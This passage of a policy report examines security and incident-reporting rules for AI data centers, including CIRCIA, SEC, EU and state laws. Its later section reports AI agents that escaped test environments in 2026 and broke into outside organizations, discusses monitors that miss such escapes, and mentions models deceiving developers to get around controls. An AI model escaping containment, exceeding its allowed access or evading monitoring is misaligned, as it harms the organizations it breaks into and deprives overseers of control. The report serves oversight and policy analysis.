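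| Highest standard fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |

In both the EU and Britain, the maximum fine is whichever amount is greater. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the British maximum would be $400 million. The threat of that fine would make up the $200 million shortfall in the earlier example only if the company thought it had at least a 50% chance of receiving it if it left out the safeguard.

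NIS2 also requires companies to report serious incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The British bill would set the same first two deadlines and require data centers to alert customers who may be affected, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

NIS2's definition of a data center service excludes a facility that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, so an AI developer's private training cluster could fall outside it. The British bill would cover the same cluster once it reached 10 megawatts, enough to power several thousand accelerators.

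Neither law was written mainly to stop the theft of model weights. The UK government justifies its bill by pointing to outages, noting that 62% of large British businesses rely on data center services. An operator could reasonably spend more on backup power than on shielding. However, the British bill would let ministers order a regulated company to take particular steps for national security, which could include protecting against a foreign intelligence service.

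The government expanded the bill as it went through Parliament. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. In October, ministers proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

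The EU's AI Act addresses weights much more directly, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to any such model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, so it can cover a cluster in Texas that has never served a European customer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

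The word "adequate" leaves a lot open to interpretation. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A company could therefore argue that it complies even if it could not stop a foreign intelligence service. A finished NIST standard would give European regulators a more precise benchmark for judging the company's security.

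### Insurers, lenders and large customers

Insurers have improved ordinary security before. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Similar conditions on coverage could make AI companies fix obvious weaknesses.

Insurance would do less to protect model weights, because insurers have little reason to reward companies for preventing losses they do not cover. Cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets, so an insurer may owe little if a spy copies a model. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies.

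Premium discounts would also be too small. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for $500 million of coverage, and its insurer offers 20% off for buying the $300 million safeguard. The developer would save $2 million a year.

Lenders that finance data centers have good reason to insist on reliable power, insurance and physical protection, but not on limits to outgoing data. They usually expect to be repaid from the rent, which may stop if a fire or an attack on the cooling closes the building, but continues if a thief copies the tenant's model. A lender to the AI developer itself would care more about the theft of model weights, because it could reduce the developer's future income.

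Large customers already ask for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and some want more. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's security chief published an open letter urging software suppliers to put security ahead of releasing features quickly. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks' contracts with technology suppliers for important services to include the right to inspect those suppliers. European regulators also directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a bank mainly wants its records kept private and its service kept running, and neither requires protecting a model that is still in training.

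AI developers that rent their computers have more reason than any other customer to demand better protection for weights. WilmerHale advises data center companies to allocate security obligations by contract. A developer could negotiate a lease that requires two people to approve access to its servers, or that lets it send in its own testers. The largest developers spend enough on computing to have real bargaining power. But their contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much security these developers demand or whether they check that they get it.

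## When must a cyberattack on an AI data center be reported?

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. IAPS writes that the executives believed the hacker was acting alone, with no ties to a foreign government.

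In December 2026, a privately owned AI company in the same position would usually still have no duty to tell the federal government. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, will impose that duty on many companies, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect.

### What reporting is for

A report can warn other possible victims. If the hacker reached OpenAI's forum through a flaw in a common messaging product, a report could have helped other developers fix the same flaw. Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way* lists this kind of warning among CIRCIA's purposes, along with sending help to victims.

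The government also learns from reports what attackers are doing, and CISA expects them to help it spot patterns and fill gaps in its information. OpenAI concluded on its own that the hacker who breached it had no ties to a foreign state, but the FBI or NSA might have recognized the hacker's methods from other attacks. IAPS adds that a better-informed government could declassify some of its intelligence and share it with companies.

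Finally, reporting can make weak security more expensive for a company, but only if the public finds out about the attack. CIRCIA reports will be confidential, so they will mainly serve the first two purposes.

### The unfinished rule

CIRCIA requires the organizations it covers ("covered entities") to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. It missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then a target of May 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

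CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on November 10, and the rule does not appear to have come out since. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that these reviews can last up to 90 days, so this one could run until December 30. Congress then gets time to examine a major rule before it takes effect, so the first mandatory reports will probably come in 2027. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

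The final text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's note from October, says it is unclear how much CISA changed its 2024 proposal. Fein and colleagues do not expect the requirements to change substantially, so the proposal is still the best guide to what companies will have to do.

### Which attacks would count

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that "actually jeopardizes" a computer system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. A company must report an incident if it leads to any of four results.

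| Result | Example at an AI data center |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | A thief copies a checkpoint, or a saboteur alters the training data |
| Serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations | An intruder takes over the controls for the chillers |
| Disruption of the company's business or services | An attack shuts down a public chatbot |
| Unauthorized access through a compromised cloud company, other data host or supplier | A hacker uses a cloud administrator's account to read a developer's files |

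To decide whether an incident is substantial, a company would consider its type, volume, result and duration, according to the National Law Review. In the last row of the table, the loss doesn't have to be substantial, so a developer would have to report even a small intrusion if the hacker came in through its cloud company. This rule suits AI data centers, where attackers can exploit the gaps between companies that share responsibility for security.

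The rule would apply whatever the cause, so an employee's theft of a drive containing model weights would probably count. A distillation attack is harder to classify, because the attacker asks questions through ordinary accounts and never accesses the weights. Near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not, generally fall outside the rule because nothing was "actually" in jeopardy. Attacks by testers the company hired generally fall outside it too.

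The company must describe the affected systems and where they are, the vulnerabilities the attacker used, and the defenses in place at the time. It must also send updates as it learns more and keep its records for two years. The descriptions of defenses could be especially useful for a data center standard. If 20 companies reported that attackers had bypassed the same control, and CISA passed this on to NIST, NIST would have good reason to strengthen that control in an overlay.

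### Would AI companies be covered?

AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own, but most AI companies probably belong to the information technology sector. Paul, Weiss (2024) describes that sector as broadly including companies that provide hardware, software, systems and services. A company only has to be an "active participant" in a sector to belong to it, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*.

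The proposal then covers any company that exceeds the government's size limit for a small business in its industry. It also covers companies of any size that meet at least one of a list of specific criteria, such as knowingly supplying information technology to the federal government.

Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* lists a size limit of $40 million in annual revenue for a cloud infrastructure provider. The limit for a software publisher is $47 million, according to Venable (2024).

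| Company | Size limit | Other criteria it may meet | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | $40 million | Federal customers, defense contracts | Yes |
| Specialist AI data center company | Probably $40 million | Perhaps none, if it serves only AI developers | Yes, if its revenue is above the limit |
| AI developer | Probably $47 million | Federal customers, defense contracts | Yes, if it has large sales or federal customers |
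| Maker of cooling controls | Depends on its industry | Sells operational technology | Yes, at any size |

A new developer might not have to report an attack even if its model weights were among the most valuable in the country. Suppose it has raised $5 billion and trained a frontier model but has not sold anything yet. If CISA treated it as a software publisher, it would fall below the revenue limit, and without government customers it might not meet any other criterion for reporting.

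CIRCIA would cover more of a company's systems than most government contracts do. Fein and colleagues note that a covered entity must report a qualifying incident even if the affected systems are not themselves critical infrastructure. A developer that kept its government work in a separate enclave would therefore still have to report a theft from its training cluster.

However, CISA may drop the size test. Many participants at its June 2026 town halls asked it to, and CISA did not commit either way. Without the test, the big cloud operators and developers would still be covered because they have federal customers. A company that rents accelerators only to AI developers might not be, unless CISA decided that it was knowingly supporting a federal system through one of its tenants.

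CISA could close these gaps by adding a criterion based on computing power, like the one in the 2023 AI order's reporting requirement. That would cover both the new developer without revenue and the company that serves only other AI companies.

### Protection for companies that report

A company may hesitate to report an attack if it thinks the government will use the report against it. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, describes several protections. The public cannot get a company's incident report through freedom of information laws, regulators cannot base a penalty on it, and people suing the company cannot use it as evidence. The company also has some protection against lawsuits over the incident report itself.

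The protections do not extend to the incident itself. A regulator can act on the same facts if a whistleblower provides them, and a customer whose data leaked can still sue using other evidence.

If CISA learns of an incident that a company did not report, the agency can first ask for information and then issue a subpoena. The company has a week to appeal the subpoena. If it still refuses to comply, CISA can ask the Justice Department to take it to court, or refer it for a possible ban on federal contracts. CISA may also share what it gets by subpoena with prosecutors and regulators, so a company is better protected if it reports on time.

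These powers are limited. CISA cannot fine a company just for missing the deadline, and a ban on federal contracts has little effect on a company that has none. CISA must also first learn of the incident from someone else, and OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year.

### Other reporting deadlines

DFARS clause 252.204-7012 already requires defense contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. It covers incidents that affect controlled unclassified information (CUI), the systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the Defense Department considers operationally critical. About 72,000 contractors and subcontractors report under the clause, according to Poireault.

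Civilian agencies may soon have a similar rule for their contractors. A version proposed in June 2026 would require contractors to report unauthorized access to controlled unclassified information (CUI) within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). An earlier draft would have given them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Lawyers told Starks that the final rule could arrive by the end of 2026.

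The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on the US stock market to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and companies have to decide whether it is without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

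Every state also has a data breach law. California's, for example, gives companies 30 days to notify residents. But these laws protect personal information, such as Social Security numbers, and model weights are not personal information. Another California law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

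### A theft of weights, day by day

Suppose CIRCIA's proposed rule is in force and a thief steals the weights of a model in training. The developer is publicly traded and has a defense contract, but its training cluster holds no CUI or personal information.

| Day | What happens | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | A monitor flags a large outgoing transfer | None yet, because the company has only a suspicion |
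| Wednesday, day 2, 9 a.m. | Investigators conclude that someone copied the latest checkpoint | CIRCIA's 72 hours begin |
| Saturday, day 5, 9 a.m. | Investigators are still looking for the way in | Report to CISA due |
| Wednesday, day 9 | Executives decide that the theft is material | The SEC's four business days begin |
| Tuesday, day 15 | The company files its disclosure | Public disclosure due |
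| Friday, day 32 | The investigation continues | Notice to Californians due, if the thief had also taken their personal information |

The Defense Department's clause would not require a report to the department, because the thief did not touch the systems the clause covers. SB 53 would require a report to California only if someone was hurt.

None of the deadlines in the table would prevent the theft of the weights. A thief with a fast connection could copy them in a few hours, probably before the company had met to discuss the attack. The report to CISA is mainly useful to other developers. If the thief got in through a flaw in a server's management controller, CISA could warn other developers over the weekend, instead of their learning of the attack from the public disclosure ten days later. The disclosure also might not describe the flaw, since the SEC doesn't require technical details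 that would make it harder for the company to respond to the attack.

Both deadlines also depend on what the company knows and decides. If it took eight months to notice the theft, it would still meet every deadline. Its executives might also decide that the theft was not material, because the company still had the model and could keep selling access to it. That view would be hard to defend for a frontier model, but investors could challenge it only if they learned about the theft.

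If the developer rented the cluster, the cloud company would have its own 72 hours, starting when it reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred. It might know about the attack on Monday and not tell the developer until Thursday. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notification in their contracts with suppliers. A deadline of a few hours would be reasonable for a developer with model weights on someone else's servers, because the developer might still be able to cut the connection.

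Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, the developer would not have to make the report to CISA listed in the table. If it were privately owned, it would not have to make the SEC disclosure either, and could keep the entire theft secret.

### Does mandatory disclosure improve security?

The best-known study is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. States adopted their breach laws in different years, so the study could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states that did not have one yet. It used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

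The effect is real but modest, and it may not have come from better security. People who receive a breach notice can freeze their credit or cancel a card, which prevents identity theft even if the company changes nothing. No one can cancel a stolen model, so the study is only weak evidence that disclosure would protect model weights.

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies chose to disclose with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The researchers concluded that managers tend to hide the more serious attacks. This is good evidence for mandatory disclosure, since a voluntary system would miss the cases that matter most.

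These figures also suggest roughly how much disclosure could cost an AI company. For a developer worth $100 billion, a fall of 0.7% is $700 million and a fall of 3.6% is $3.6 billion. In the earlier example, the company's loss from a breach had to rise by more than $2 billion before the $300 million safeguard was worth buying, so only the larger fall would justify buying it. But some of that fall may have been investors' reaction to the secrecy itself, and a share price can recover.

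All of this evidence concerns public disclosure. A confidential report to CISA would not move a share price, so CIRCIA is unlikely to have the same effect on what companies spend. Its benefits depend more on how CISA uses the reports, which outsiders will find hard to measure. CISA could help by publishing yearly totals and the most common causes, without naming the victims.

### Duplicate reports

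Companies complain most often that they will have to report the same incident several times. Jaikaran writes that a federal council counted more than 50 federal reporting requirements, in addition to state ones. The power companies that supply data centers also face this problem. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultant AMPYX CYBER, says a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

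CIRCIA has an exception for companies that send substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time, if that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. The 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that qualified. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

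The Defense Department's clause looks like the easiest place to start, because it has the same 72-hour deadline and applies to many companies. The SEC's rule is a poor fit because its deadline depends on investors' interests and the disclosure it requires leaves out most of what CISA needs to warn other companies.

Companies also object to the deadline. In comments on the civilian contracting rule, the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days instead of 72 hours. An industry source told Starks that the 72 hours came from discussions between government and companies, not from a study of what works best. But a month would be far too long for a warning about stolen weights, since the same attacker could steal from several other developers in that time. CISA says a company can report what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later. That seems fair, although even a partial report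 is a burden for a company in the middle of an attack.

### Too many reports for CISA

Some town hall participants said that CISA's definition of an incident would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. CISA chose a threshold that Jaikaran describes as relatively low in order to spot significant attacks and their patterns.

CISA expects the rule to apply to about 316,000 organizations and to produce more than 200,000 reports. That would be about 50 a day if they were spread evenly over the 11 years that CISA's cost estimate covers. CISA said it would need 122 more full-time employees and major technology upgrades, according to King & Spalding. Each new employee would handle about 150 reports a year, but a single report of stolen frontier weights could need weeks of expert attention.

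CISA has also had trouble keeping the staff it needs. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was about to hire while it finished the rule. New employees will help, but few people understand accelerator firmware or training networks. CISA could pass reports from AI data centers to a small team with specialists from NSA and NIST. These reports would probably be few enough for the team to read them all.

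The cost to companies looks low. CISA estimates that the rule would cost about $2.6 billion in total over 11 years. Even if covered organizations paid all of it, they would each pay an average of around $750 a year. A large AI company would pay more than that, but still very little compared with what it spends on computing.

### A database worth stealing

The reports could be valuable to an attacker. Some town hall participants warned that CISA would collect details of many companies' systems, defenses and unfixed weaknesses in one place. This is a serious concern for AI data centers because a foreign intelligence service could use the reports to choose its next target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although CISA found no evidence that they took any data.

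CISA acknowledged the risk and said it was open to suggestions for narrowing what companies have to include. It could, for example, accept a short first report that covers only what other companies need to protect themselves. The reporting company could withhold details of its weight enclave's layout until it had fixed the problem, or let CISA's staff read them only on the company's own computers.

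### Sharing information voluntarily

A mandatory reporting rule will not cover near misses, which can be very informative. If a developer catches a job applicant's laptop trying to reach its checkpoint servers, other developers would want to know even though nothing was stolen.

The main legal protection for voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share technical information about threats with each other and the government, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which matters when the companies are direct competitors. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* points out that the act does not require anyone to report an incident.

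The law covers things like a malicious file, a suspicious internet address or a newly found vulnerability. It less clearly covers a warning about a particular job applicant, so companies may still be nervous about sharing what they know about possible insiders.

Congress has let the law lapse several times. It expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026. More short extensions followed, and the current one ends on December 11, 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

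Three dozen business groups asked Congress for a longer, ten-year renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

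On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again while funding the government until March 19, 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, which should make a longer renewal easier.

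The repeated lapses can discourage sharing because companies need time to set it up. A developer's lawyers might spend months agreeing on what its security team can send to a rival, and they are unlikely to approve an arrangement whose legal protection could expire in a week. A company can still share during a lapse, but it takes on more legal risk.

The administration is trying to encourage cybersecurity information sharing in other ways. On December 7, the White House told regulators to review their policies and find lawful ways to promote voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). For example, a regulator might promise not to investigate a company over a vulnerability it disclosed voluntarily.

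The 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries already have such a center. Banks have shared warnings through theirs since 1999. A member sends the center details of an attack, and the center can remove the member's name before sharing them. The other members then check their own systems for signs of the same attack.

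An AI center could be useful with only a few dozen members, because the same foreign agencies probably target all of them. But the Action Plan set no date or budget for the center and did not say who could join. If only AI developers joined, the center would leave out the cloud companies that run the servers and the suppliers that write the firmware. If it admitted hundreds of companies, developers would share less for fear of a leak. The center could partly solve this by sending the most sensitive warnings only to a small inner group and the rest to a wider membership.

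Several of the largest AI developers agreed in 2025 to voluntarily share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that trust each other can spread warnings quickly this way. But each member still decides what to share, and the research on hidden attacks suggests that companies will be least willing to share the worst ones.

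## How are incidents caused by AI systems themselves reported?

Laws on reporting cyber incidents mainly address people who break into computer systems. AI agents are AI systems that can act on their own, for example by running code or sending messages. In the summer of 2026, agents from several companies escaped their developers' test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an escape.

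Developers' agents run in AI data centers, sometimes close to the weights of the models that run them. An agent that can leave a test environment might also be able to copy those weights. A report on how far the agent got could help NIST learn which safeguards failed.

### When the AI system is the source

US agencies use the term "control incident" when an AI system causes the incident, unlike an ordinary cyberattack, where a computer system is the target. The AI system may have had permission to use everything it accessed.

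NIST takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from FISMA. An event qualifies if it endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. It also qualifies if it violates, or is about to violate, the law or an organization's security policies.

Anthropic (2026) told NIST in March that this definition does not fit agents well. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either one. If 1,000 emails arrived last month, 200 came from that person, and 10 meet both conditions, the agent deletes 1,190 emails instead of 10. In another example, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is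 allowed to read. Neither example involves an attack, and both agents used access that someone had given them. Anthropic also pointed out that all seven example incidents in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, begin with "an attacker".

Microsoft told NIST much the same, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of more than 80 comments on agent security. Most of the organizations that commented wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a separate one for agents.

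Anthropic's argument is weaker against the second half of the definition. The salary example could count as an incident if the employer had a policy against looking up colleagues' pay. But CIRCIA's proposed rule uses only the first half, so a developer whose agent misused its own access might not have to report it. Anthropic asked NIST for a shared vocabulary and said the goal was not a "bright-line test". A vocabulary would help researchers compare failures, but a regulator would need a clearer test to enforce a reporting duty.

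Guidance written for ordinary attacks can also lead to a poor response. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. A company that cannot tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

### The cases of summer 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies have said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

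| Developer | Who was affected | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the site where developers share models | OpenAI published a report, told the EU's AI Office, and let the nonprofit METR investigate |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach |
| Google | Three companies | Google told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
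| Meta | An outside company | NPR covered it on August 8 |
| Anthropic | Outside organizations | Anthropic published a report on its own incidents |

OpenAI warned Australia by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline would prevent such a long delay, but the law would not clearly apply to OpenAI here because the agent endangered Australia's systems rather than OpenAI's own.

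Google's case raises a different problem, because the model hacked the three companies while an outside lab was testing it. The lab may know first that something has gone wrong, while Google knows more about the model. Unless their contract specifies who must warn the victims, each may wait for the other to do it.

The public cases could be a small fraction of the total. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Companies cannot report escapes that their monitors miss, and METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

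Companies also have little legal reason to report these incidents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Most known cases did not expose personal data, so state data breach laws would usually not apply either. In *Out of Bounds*, a CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) sees the Hugging Face case as evidence of deep flaws in developers' security and the government's oversight of AI.

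### The October 2026 guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the government's most detailed response so far. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, its controls or its security measures. A near miss is an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

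The table applies the two definitions to some invented examples.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals a checkpoint | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's server on its own | Yes, at the other company | Yes |
| An agent with access to a bank account makes a large payment that nobody approved | Depends on the company's policies | Yes |
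| A hacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent follows them and leaks files | Yes | No, because the hacker instructed the agent |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a gateway blocks it | Possibly, as a threatened policy violation | Usually a near miss |

This definition fills much of the gap Anthropic described. The salary example would probably count, because the agent got around an implicit limit on what it should know. The case of the deleted emails is less clear, since the user told the agent to delete emails and it misunderstood which ones.

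However, the agencies do not describe control incidents consistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes them as actions with "real-world impacts", but the guidance also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that read only the press release might decide that an agent breaking into the company's own checkpoint storage was not a control incident.

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a company should give agents only the access they need, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and run drills. It should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights. To detect incidents, it should watch for unexpected activity and check that its monitoring works. To respond, it should keep evidence and shut down the unwanted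 activity. To recover, it should verify that its containment holds before letting agents resume work.

The report stage has three practices:

- **Coordinate with affected parties.** The victims usually need to know first, because they may have to close a hole or change passwords. The agencies also advise developers to set up a channel where outsiders can report incidents to them, which would help if a victim noticed the break-in before the developer did.
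- **Notify government.** An agency could warn other possible victims and help to work out whether an attacker was secretly directing the agent. A company may need weeks to rule that out alone, so it should not wait until it knows whether the event was a control incident or an ordinary cyberattack.
- **Share information publicly.** Other developers can learn from the failure, and customers can judge how the company handled it. Technical details might need to wait until the victims have fixed their systems.

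No federal rule requires companies to follow any of this. The October guidance would also have allowed OpenAI to wait a month before telling Australia.

The guidance also doesn't specify how serious an incident has to be before each practice applies. The agencies tell companies to set their own severity scores, and list a common approach to scoring as future work. One developer might give its top score to any entry into an outside system, while another might reserve it for cases where the agent took data. The first company might then call the government immediately about a break-in that the second would report only in an internal memo.

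NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, and it plans more work on these problems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the resulting report, lists updates to SP 800-61 and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the next steps. Data center operators should have clear responsibilities too, because a cloud company may be the first to see an agent's strange traffic but would have to ask the developer what the agent's instructions were.

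Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect published NIST standards to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence lawsuits, and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. If an agent hacked an organization, that organization could then cite the October practices to argue that a careful developer would have warned it sooner.

### What the law requires

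California, New York and the EU have binding rules for reporting incidents involving the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Essentially the same | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
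| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to an authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
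| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which will also take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden any of the three state laws.

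The states' narrow definitions matter more than their deadlines. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore not have made OpenAI tell anyone sooner about the Australian breach.

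The EU's definition does not easily fit the Hugging Face case either, because the case involved no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The voluntary code of practice is the most relevant of these texts for data centers because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

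OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation could help settle what counts as a serious incident. It could also discourage reporting if other developers conclude that they would attract less attention by saying nothing than by reporting an event they may not be required to report.

The maximum penalties differ between California and the EU. California's is $1 million, which would pay for five hours of computing on the earlier example's cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

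*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that the EU code and recent US state laws both rely on safety policies that developers write for themselves, and recommends that China require such policies too. Incident reports would help regulators check whether those policies work, but only if the reports cover failures well short of a catastrophe.

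### An official investigator

A bill before Congress in October 2026 would create a federal body to investigate hacks driven by AI. It does not appear to have passed, and the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters may have to reintroduce it.

Developers largely choose who investigates them. Johnson reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. The research groups may understand AI agents better than an ordinary security firm does, but any investigator that needs the developer's permission can see only what the developer agrees to show it.

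The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a useful model for investigating AI incidents. It can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines, and people suing over a crash cannot use its reports in court. The government created a similar board for cyberattacks in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could not compel companies to cooperate, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI would be more useful if Congress gave it subpoena power and made its members harder to dismiss.

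*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" explaining why a frontier model is safe enough before they release it. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and demand information about the cause.

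This definition would cover many events that the state laws do not. If a developer claimed that its model could not leave a test environment, it might have to tell the government about even a failed attempt that came close. But a developer that made vague claims would have less to report, so the agency would need to reject weak safety cases. The rule also applies only from public release, while the summer's incidents often involved models still in testing.

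### Near misses and the example of aviation

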